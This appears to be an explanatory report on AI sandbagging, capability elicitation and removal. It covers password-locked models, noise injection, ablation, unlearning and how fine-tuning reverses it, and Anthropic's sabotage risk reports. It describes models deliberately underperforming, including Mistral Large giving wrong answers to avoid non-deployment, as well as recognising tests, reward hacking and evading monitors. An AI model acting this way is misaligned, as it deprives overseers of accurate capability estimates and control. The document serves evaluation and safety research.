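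The researchers later ran the missing experiment, and Oak's score on the hacking challenges more than doubled. The table shows the results for each case where a model was sandbagging by more than five percentage points, and for three of the improvements in benign models.

| Model and test | Before training | After one demonstration | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
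| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (benign), science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Yew (benign), science | 26% | 35% | – |
| Maple (benign), tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |

After training on a single demonstration, every sandbagging model did at least as well as it did with the password, so the training fully elicited the hidden ability. It was less reliable for identifying sandbaggers, because the benign models improved too. Without tic-tac-toe, a cut-off of 15 points would have separated the two groups in this table. But nobody knew that in advance, and two sandbagging models are far too few to show that the same cut-off would work on a third.

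A developer can often choose safeguards without knowing whether a model was sandbagging. If a model scores 64% on hacking challenges after training, the developer can set safeguards for that level of ability, whether the model had been hiding its ability, had been given poor prompts or learned something from the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but they still want better detection, because deliberate sandbagging would be a sign of much wider trouble and people would need evidence of it to respond. *Below-Chance Blindness* notes that most available methods recover hidden ability rather than detect that a model is hiding it.

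This approach can overestimate what a model can do. Oak reached 64% after training, but only 41% with the password, and the ordinary model from which the red team had made it scored 56%. Some of the gain from training was therefore not the hidden ability that the password unlocked. The tic-tac-toe scores are even more inflated, since a model that has memorised one winning game has not learned to play. Overestimating is safe when the score serves as an upper bound, but a developer who takes such scores literally will restrict some harmless models.

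The choice of training data also mattered a lot. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on nearly everything and the training apparently removed a general habit. Oak underperformed only on hacking, so its underperformance never showed up when it was trained on other tasks, and that training did not change its hacking score. The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests. This stopped the refusals but did not raise either sandbagging model's scores, although earlier researchers had some success with data closer to the tests. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, with ambiguous results.

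It is unclear how far these results apply to a model that nobody has built to sandbag. Both sandbagging models were made from Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals, and that such a model might adapt to attempts to unlock it.

### Training a model that is better than its teachers

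The blue team got its demonstrations from a stronger model. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use, and for some work, such as original research, it may not be able to recognise the best answer.

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover its full performance using only weaker models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor was almost enough to do this. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning left a gap that reinforcement learning then closed.

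The weak demonstrations come first because they break the model's habit of underperforming. They don't need to show it how to do its best work. The model then makes some good attempts, which reinforcement learning can reward. Reinforcement learning on its own almost always led to reward hacking, meaning that the model found ways to satisfy its weak supervisor without doing better work.

This is encouraging evidence that demonstrations can be useful even when they are worse than the model's best work, provided the model cannot tell training from deployment. When the models in the study could tell the difference, they could perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. More training of the same kind would not help, since such a model already does everything the training rewards.

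The condition may be hard to meet with current models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being evaluated or reasoned about being graded, and did not always write this down. A model that can recognise a test may well be able to tell training from deployment too, though the two abilities are not quite the same. A developer who relies on this kind of training therefore needs separate evidence that the model can't recognise the training.

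### Do tests only ever give lower bounds?

A common objection is that no test can establish an upper bound on a model's ability. Solving 40% of a set of problems shows only that the model can solve at least 40%. Even if many elicitation methods fail to raise that figure, another might succeed.

This is logically correct. The upper bound depends on both the test and a separate argument that nobody who matters will do better than the testers did. People rely on similar reasoning elsewhere. If an expert with good tools can't open a safe in half an hour, an insurer may reasonably accept it for a building where a guard passes every twenty minutes. The insurer doesn't need to know that nobody could ever open the safe.

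The argument is fairly strong when the worry is human misuse, because a developer can compare its testers' time, skill and access with those of likely attackers. It is weaker when the worry is the model itself, because the developer then depends on the premises about training, and the evidence for them comes from models that researchers built to underperform.

That evidence is also thin. In all five sandbagging cases in the table, one demonstration recovered the hidden ability. Even five independent successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a method that fails 45% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and these were not independent, since four involved the same model. Such experiments also measure success against a level of performance that the researchers already know from using the password. If no password or prompt had ever brought out an ability, nobody could check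 whether training had brought it out.

Elicitation can still be very informative even when it doesn't establish an upper bound on a model's ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that half of the models with the skill would sandbag on an ordinary test while the rest would pass. Models without the skill always fail. A failed test then lowers the estimate from 20% to about 11%. If the developer first fine-tunes the model on the task, and this recovers the skill in nine out of ten sandbagging models, a failed test lowers the estimate to about 1.2%. If the training instead fails in 45% of sandbagging models, which is the pessimistic figure, the estimate falls to about 5.3%, still less than half of what it would be without training.

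A developer can therefore use the results while acknowledging that they are uncertain. It can report which methods its testers used, how much effort they spent and how well the same methods worked on password-locked models, and it can assume the model is able to do somewhat better than its best score. It can't reasonably treat a score from a quick test with one prompt as the limit of the model's ability.

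### What testers outside the company can't see

Usually only the developer and the testers it chooses can fine-tune the model or use a helpful-only version. Everyone else tests the public product with the developer's safeguards in place, so the model could also answer poorly because the developer has deliberately made it do worse.

This became a real case on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. On most restricted subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, a flagged request to Fable 5 went to a weaker model and the user saw a notice. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that Fable 5 would itself answer requests about building the most advanced language models, while hidden interventions limited how well it did so. Anthropic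 estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

To a tester, a model under such a safeguard looks much like Oak, which did worse on one subject and normally on the rest. The tester is in a weaker position than the blue team, which had the models themselves and could eventually train them. Better prompts don't help much, because the developer can intervene again on the new request. Asking the model whether it was doing its best wouldn't settle the matter either, because it may not have any information about what the developer's software is doing to it.

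According to the same essay, people who want to defeat a safeguard often send many versions of a request to learn which ones the system blocks, and a hidden safeguard gives them much less to learn from. But hiding it also hides mistakes. When users can see that a safeguard has wrongly blocked harmless work, they complain and the developer can correct it. A commenter on the essay describes being moved to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a research paper, and says its work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without being told.

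*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes researchers' protests against the hidden limits in the hours after the release and quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to a weaker model and rewritten the system card to match. The company expected the visible version to flag more harmless requests by mistake, at least at first.

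Visible safeguards still make measurement difficult, as outside testers of Fable 5 found. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the weaker model answered the ones Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures the underlying model's ability, but the testers knew which questions the safeguards had affected, so they could publish both scores and explain the difference. If the safeguards had been hidden, the testers would have had a single score and no reason to question it.

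It is hard for outsiders to tell whether any developer still uses hidden limits of this kind, because a developer that kept them secret would look the same as one that had none. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and invites organisations with a legitimate need in those fields to apply for the less restricted Mythos. It doesn't announce any hidden limits. That is weak evidence that there are none, since Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard only in a 319-page system card and left it out of the launch announcement.

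Testers can get around the problem if the developer gives them the model without its safeguards. Anthropic says it lets some external evaluators test versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. These evaluators can compare the scores to see how much of a weak result is due to that training. Those who have only the public product must rely on the developer's account of what the safeguards do.

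## Removing a capability, or whatever hides it, without asking the model

Developers can use ablation for two purposes. They might disable something that could make the model underperform, such as the mechanism behind its refusals, to get a more accurate test result. Or they might remove the dangerous ability itself to make the model safer to release.

A developer can apply either intervention unconditionally. If the developer removed virology knowledge only from models that did well on a virology test, a model that denied knowing any virology and then scored badly would keep whatever knowledge it had. Under an unconditional rule, the developer would try to remove that knowledge regardless of the model's denial or score.

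### Disabling what might hold a model back

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is a point on a flat map. A direction in this space is a pattern of change across the whole list, and some directions correspond to something recognisable. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which a single direction largely controlled whether a model refused a request.

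Projecting out a direction removes the part of each activation that lies along it. If h is the activation and r is the direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, then:

new activation = h − (h · r) r

Here h · r means multiplying the matching numbers in h and r and adding the results. Suppose h is (5, 5) and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · r is 3 + 4 = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The same is true for every input, so later layers can't use that direction to determine whether the model refuses.

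A model could also have a direction that represents being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A developer who found such a direction could project it out before every test, without asking the model whether it had noticed the test.

Sandbagging may sometimes depend on a single direction too. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used four methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to make three small models sandbag. Early layers encoded whether to underperform as a value along one direction, and a later layer used that value in producing the answer. When the researchers reset that value, at a layer in between, to what it would be for an honest answer, the models recovered their full ability.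 But the researchers knew which models were sandbagging and had honest answers to compare. A tester with an ordinary model would have to find the direction without that help, and a model that sandbagged without being made to might not use a single direction.

Disabling part of a model can also damage it. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about film directors and added a defence meant to misdirect ablation. In five of these models, ablating refusal directions by projecting them out reduced refusals from nearly 100% to about 3% or less. The models then named the right director at most 46% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. But on a separate set of questions, they ranked the right director first out of four at least 94% of the time. The models therefore knew a good deal more than their low scores suggested, though the researchers couldn't tell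 whether the defence or the ablation had lowered those scores. A careful developer would test a model with and without the ablation and use the higher score.

### Adding noise

A tester who can't find a suitable direction can instead make small random changes throughout the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such changes usually make a model perform worse. If it performs better, they may have disrupted whatever was suppressing the ability while leaving much of the ability intact.

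In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on eight models. They tested each model with random noise added at 100 increasing strengths, and repeated this with five different sets of random numbers. They divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. Ordinary models had ratios between 1 and 1.14, while sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier that used only these ratios was right 96.2% of the time, on average, about models left out of its training.

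In most of these experiments, the researchers had told or trained the model to do badly. The exception was Mistral Large, which was told to do its best on grade-school mathematics but then read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that it was giving wrong answers to stay below the threshold. With noise, two versions of the model solved all 30 and did not comment on the note. The ratio was 1.515, compared with 1.075 when the note instead warned against doing badly.

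A higher score doesn't always reveal hidden ability. A model that avoids the right answers might score only 5% on questions with four options. Noise that reduced it to guessing would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5. Some of the largest ratios in the study come from multiple-choice tests, so they may overstate how much ability the noise recovered. Guessing can't explain the Mistral Large result, because those problems had no answer options. Picking the best of 500 scores also inflates the ratio, especially with only 30 problems, but the comparison models' scores, also the best of 500, rose much less.

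More seriously, noise can also improve a model that isn't sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues found that the method did not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary poor elicitation. The noise can also destroy the ability before it disrupts the sandbagging, which Tice and colleagues think may happen more often on harder tasks. A model whose score doesn't rise may therefore still be sandbagging. Running a test 500 times is practical for short questions but takes a great deal of computing when each run takes an AI agent hours.

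### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to make the model itself less dangerous by filtering its training data, before there is a model to test or question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The resulting models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the model's parameters) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

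Data filtering is limited by the accuracy of the filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may infer harmful information from the harmless text that remains. If the ability survives, the developer has to run another round of training. A user can also put the missing information in a prompt.

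In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They alternated between training models on filtered text and pushing them to become worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made models worse at predicting other kinds of text, but the trade-off improved as the models got larger.

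### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Developers can also let a model learn a dangerous subject, but confine that knowledge to a part of the network they can later remove. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a few per cent of each layer for the subject, and articles labelled as biology could change only that part. For a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

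This method tolerates some labelling mistakes, because once the network starts storing biology in the reserved part, unlabelled biology tends to end up there too. In a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million tokens of Spanish.

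Restoring biology to the Wikipedia model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 50. The penalty for making the part removable was equivalent to about 5% of the computing power used in training. But the model had only 254 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted biology text, not whether it could help anyone do something dangerous.

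### Unlearning a finished model

Unlearning is more convenient, because a developer can start after a test reveals a problem. RMU, for example, pushes a model's activations towards a random direction when the model processes text on the forbidden subject, while keeping them close to their original values on other text. This can lower test scores a lot, but it may only suppress the knowledge.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives 25%. The methods reduced this to between 24% and 32%, but the researchers could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. After the most effective tampering attack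 on each, seven of the eight unlearned models scored between 57% and 71%. The other reached only 36%, but it had lost much of its general ability too, and often struggled to write fluently.

Recovering a hidden capability doesn't always require retraining the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which projecting out directions raised an unlearned model's biology score to 64.7%, almost exactly its score before unlearning (64.4%). The unlearning had apparently added something that suppressed the knowledge, and the projection disabled it.

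Unlearning was still unreliable in late 2026. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested a range of methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, such as geography and programming in Perl. None of the methods met all three of their requirements, which were to remove the ability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact.

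In one of their attempts to remove a model's skill in Perl, which edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, leaving little chance of stopping at the right moment. In five later runs with a fixed stopping rule, three damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. All five runs that edited a single layer stayed within the limits on side effects, but fine-tuning on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in every one of them.

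Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Unlearning may be more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where users can't edit its parameters.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures occur because most methods change a model's current answers but not how fast it would learn better ones. For a small step of fine-tuning, the gain in ability is roughly the step size multiplied by how strongly training pushes the model in directions that raise that ability. Two models that give identical answers can still differ greatly in this second factor.

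Their own method is meant to reduce it by making the relevant parts of the network less responsive to training. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, their model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4% for an unprotected model. This was only a small improvement on RMU, which scored 34.8% in the same experiment. RMU failed badly in other studies, so the results depend heavily on the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods, and proposes a method that leaves a model with markedly lower scores on a cybersecurity test after an attack.

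In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added removable parts to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer and trains the model to use them for a hazardous subject. The developer then removes the added experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

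| Model | Original | RMU, before → after | REX, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Most of RMU's effect disappeared, even though nobody was trying to restore the biology knowledge. REX held up better, but the comparison favours it because the researchers fine-tuned the REX models with the extra experts still attached, so that any new biology knowledge could collect there, and removed them afterwards. A developer could do the same before release, but someone who downloaded the finished model would fine-tune it without those experts, and the knowledge might return faster. On Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU caused the rest of the drop. That may be why this model's score rebounded the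 most.

### Gone, or only hidden?

Developers usually judge removal by test scores, so they still rely on the model to reveal what it can do, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. A model will fail a virology test whether it has lost the knowledge or is only hiding it. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that unlearning only hid the knowledge, a failed test leaves that estimate unchanged.

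It is even harder to tell whether removal worked when the developer tries to remove a capability without first checking that it was there. A drop from 83% to 32% at least shows that the treatment had an effect. If a model scores 27% before treatment and 26% afterwards, it may have had no knowledge to remove, or it may have been sandbagging both times. Researchers could test this by treating password-locked models and then using the password to check what was left, although the treatment might also stop the password from working.

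Asking a question in a different form can expose hidden knowledge. Proud and Fram used RMU to suppress knowledge of geography in two models. The deepest edits reduced the models' accuracy at picking the right completion to between 47% and 60%, and damaged other abilities beyond the limits the researchers had set. Yet when the researchers ranked possible answers by how strongly the model responded "yes" to each, the right answer came first every time.

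How fast a model relearns is better evidence than whether its score recovers, provided the speed is compared with that of a model that never learned the subject. Any model can learn biology from enough examples, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the knowledge was there all along. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and the RMU model only 50, which suggests that RMU had left much of the biology in place. The model with the removable part also needed 350, so it had apparently lost most of its biology.

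If a model doesn't relearn, the attack may have been too weak. In the example that starts at 50%, a failed attack lowers the estimate to about 9% if the attack recovers hidden knowledge nine times out of ten, but only to 33% if it works half the time. Proud and Fram didn't attack one of their localisation methods because their attack had failed to recover half of what ordinary RMU removed. Editing can also make a model harder to retrain. When Proud and Fram edited randomly chosen features of a model, several of the edited versions resisted relearning, although the edits did not target the subject.

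The developer also has to test the same version it releases. Developers often train models at high numerical precision and release them at a lower one, and the rounding can erase small changes. In some of Proud and Fram's experiments, unlearning changed the model's predictions 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved copies than in the versions still in training.

Filtering avoids much of the circularity, because the developer's confidence comes mainly from knowing what text the model was trained on. That confidence is only justified if the filter caught the relevant text, but people can check this by reading samples of what it let through.

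### Do unlearned models describe their gaps truthfully?

After successful unlearning, a truthful model would say it didn't know about the removed subject. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods and found that none met its standards for honesty.

After RMU, a model refused to answer or expressed uncertainty on only 1.4% of questions about the biology that RMU was meant to remove, compared with 1.9% before. It sometimes invented facts instead, such as a made-up description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. An evaluator who relied on the model's own account would not learn that anything was missing.

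Training a model to answer "I don't know" had the opposite fault. The model often gave that answer but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Other methods made models choose "I don't know" when it was the last of five options. When the researchers replaced that option with "I like the weather in California", the models chose it about as often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose each sentence about 20% of the time, as they would by guessing.

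Gu and colleagues propose a remedy called ReVa, which trains a model's activations on forgotten subjects to resemble those that accompany a refusal. When they added it to RMU, the model refused 60.9% of the questions and still refused 45.4% after a follow-up. Adding "I don't know" training to RMU instead gave a refusal rate of 63.4% at first but only 26.2% after the follow-up.

ReVa makes a model's statements about its own knowledge more accurate, but those statements may still not depend on what the model has lost. The training teaches the model to refuse when the subject comes up, so it could refuse in the same way even if it still had the knowledge. A developer therefore can't use the refusals to confirm that unlearning worked.

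### The loss of useful knowledge

Knowledge that could help someone make a virus more dangerous can also help others develop a vaccine, so removing it also takes away useful knowledge. Jin and colleagues measured this loss with MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Removing hazardous biology with REX lowered the three models' overall scores by 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Ten biology and health subjects make up only 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline, a loss of about 20 points or more on those subjects. Medical students would therefore notice a much bigger change than someone would expect from the drop in the overall score. RMU left Gemma 4 with almost the same score on these subjects as REX did, so the problem isn't specific to REX.

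Removing a capability can also weaken unrelated skills. When the researchers removed cybersecurity from Gemma 4, its grade-school mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, but the version they fine-tuned before cutting out the experts scored 69.9%.

Developers can reduce the loss by keeping two versions of a model. Putting the extra experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its hazardous-biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a developer could give the complete model to vetted researchers and release the version without those experts to everyone else. This would help an established vaccine laboratory more than a student or a small clinic without special access. A developer using filtering would have to train a second model to offer the same choice.

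An unconditional rule has these drawbacks even for models that never had the dangerous ability. A developer could exempt models that are clearly too small to be dangerous, but would then need evidence of what small models can do, even if none of it came from the models' own statements.

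## Assuming a model is capable until shown otherwise

A developer can leave a model's abilities unchanged and set safeguards as if it had a dangerous ability and might use it against its overseers. Research on deploying untrusted models starts from the same assumption. Anyone who wants looser safeguards then has to show that the model lacks the ability, and the model's own denial doesn't count as evidence.

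### Inability and safeguards

A safety case can argue that a model could not do something dangerous, or that safeguards would stop it even if it could. Suppose again that a company worries its coding agent might insert backdoors. The company could make an inability argument, that the agent isn't skilled enough to write a working backdoor, or a safeguard argument, that the company's checks would catch a backdoor even if a skilled agent wrote it.

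The inability argument fails if people believe an agent that falsely denies having a skill, or if they trust a test score that the agent deliberately kept low. Neither affects the safeguard argument, which is based on the assumption that the agent has the skill.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent can write a working backdoor, and that its checks would miss 5% of working backdoors. The table shows the chance that one attempt would succeed.

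| What the company relies on | If the 10% estimate is sound | If the agent has the skill after all |
|---|---|---|
| Inability alone | 10% | 100% |
| Safeguards alone | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 5% |

A company that distrusts its evidence of inability should plan for 5% rather than 0.5%. The 0.5% figure holds only if the two protections fail independently. An agent deceptive enough to hide its skill may also be good at getting past checks, and if it got past them half the time, the combined figure would already be 5%.

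The safeguard argument also depends on a judgement about the agent's ability, since a more skilled agent would beat the checks more often. If the company measured its 5% by asking the agent to attack the checks, an agent that held back would make them look better than they are. The agent could therefore undermine the argument by falsely denying that it can beat the checks, though not by falsely denying that it can write backdoors. The company can avoid this by having people or other models attack the checks, as long as they are at least as good at beating them as the agent is.

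### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic's safety policy required an extra argument about the risks of misaligned models once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold but published a report on sabotage anyway. In the change log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold.

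These reports still rely heavily on claims about what models cannot do. In the October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and that it could not reliably cover its tracks even when told to. After each claim, the company considered whether the model could have faked the weakness.

It gave three reasons to think the unreliability was real. Anthropic had trained the model hard to perform better, which would make sandbagging difficult. The unreliability also limited how widely Anthropic used the model, so faking it would work against most goals a scheming model might have. Finally, earlier models had improved gradually, so if this model was faking, models must have jumped suddenly from being unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to hide it.

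The reason based on training is strong for software tasks, where Anthropic put in the most effort. The reason based on motive is less convincing, because a model that mainly wanted to avoid restrictions might be willing to look weak.

Anthropic's answer about covering tracks depended on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic monitored that reasoning in all three of its sabotage tests, so a model faking incompetence would have had to decide to do so without writing anything down. But Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It was also not confident that it had elicited the model's best performance. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

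Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) discusses possible sandbagging by Opus 4.6 in two sentences. Anthropic considered sandbagging unlikely on mathematics and software tests because it had trained the model to do well on similar tasks. Sandbagging was harder to rule out on tests of sabotage, so Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability to sabotage rested partly on its argument that the model was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals.

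One of those tests gave the model an ordinary task and a secret side task to complete without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that its overseers would almost certainly catch a model this skilled if it had a real hidden goal.

An 18% success rate is good evidence that the model couldn't sustain a long campaign of sabotage, since the chance of three successes in a row is about 0.6%. But it is poor evidence that the model couldn't carry out a single damaging act, since the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 45%. Anthropic also hadn't fine-tuned the model for the test, so 18% may be too low. In a second test, of whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, Anthropic elicited the ability so poorly that it put no trust in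 the result.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Opus 4.6's overall risk was very low but not negligible. One of its two main objections is that Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. METR wanted falsifiable statements about which long tasks the model would fail, and tests of concealment that used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It was unsure whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals, because Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model may have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 might sometimes be able to evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off.

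### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey to judge that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating research. The company had automated tests for this, but the model had done so well on most of them that they could no longer rule out the ability. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its staff whether better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so.

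Staff who had worked with the model could describe weaknesses that a test might miss. They thought it struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and to weigh the organisation's priorities against each other. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%.

The unanimous result is weaker than it looks. According to METR, three of the 16 first answered that replacement within three months was likely, and two answered that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings, but METR suggests it may also have pressured people who had given the inconvenient answer. Anthropic doesn't seem to have questioned the other 11 in the same way, so any errors in their answers would have remained.

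In a separate review of the risk report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a no. It also criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Even if all 16 respondents had answered no, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 17% of all such staff believing that the model could do the job (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't reveal abilities that nobody at the company had yet discovered how to bring out.

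Anthropic had evidence that this was a real possibility. On a test of making computer code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new set of tools, more than twice its result with the standard set. The threshold was a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model therefore passed the threshold only with the new tools, although nobody suspected it of holding back.

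METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field. It based this on its own test results and on the model's public use, during which no one had reported that it had automated such a field, rather than on the survey. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It recommended replacing the survey with stricter tests, which it thought were still feasible.

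### Searching test transcripts for signs of sandbagging

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in the records of its tests for dangerous abilities. The system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the finished model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, and for signs that Opus 4.6 had considered any of these.

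Anthropic reported no sandbagging that would affect its decisions. Scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell modestly during training for unexplained reasons, but Anthropic did not believe sandbagging was the cause. It repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The sample consisted of 403 transcripts from the finished model on non-biological tasks and 597 from a helpful-only version on biological ones, according to *Sandbagging*, an online summary. This split makes sense because refusals are more likely to lower a model's score on biology.

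Transcript review is one place where a model's own words still influence a developer's judgement. Reviewers take it seriously when a model writes that it will choose a wrong answer to avoid restrictions, but they give much less weight to a statement that it is doing its best. This is reasonable, because a model with something to hide has an obvious reason to claim that it is doing its best and little reason to write that it will answer wrongly on purpose.

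The search can succeed only if a sandbagging model sometimes writes about what it is doing. If it did this in one transcript in 100, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include an example. If it did this in one in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of finding no examples in a sample of 1,000, and a 67% chance of finding none in the 403 transcripts from the finished Mythos Preview. If it never did this, a larger sample wouldn't help. A grader could still notice a suspiciously wrong answer, but would have to tell a deliberate mistake from an ordinary one.

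Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that Opus 4.6 could not carry out long, step-by-step planning without some of it appearing in the text. As evidence, it found that paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems did not reduce its success, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in the exact wording. METR doubted that this result would extend to other subjects. Deciding to give a wrong answer may also need very little planning, so Anthropic's claim is more reassuring about elaborate sabotage than about sandbagging on a multiple-choice test.

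Using a model as the grader also creates a risk that one Claude model might overlook another's misbehaviour. Anthropic thought this unlikely after its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from its most important monitoring and found few serious omissions. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews and have people check their judgements.

### The August 2026 report

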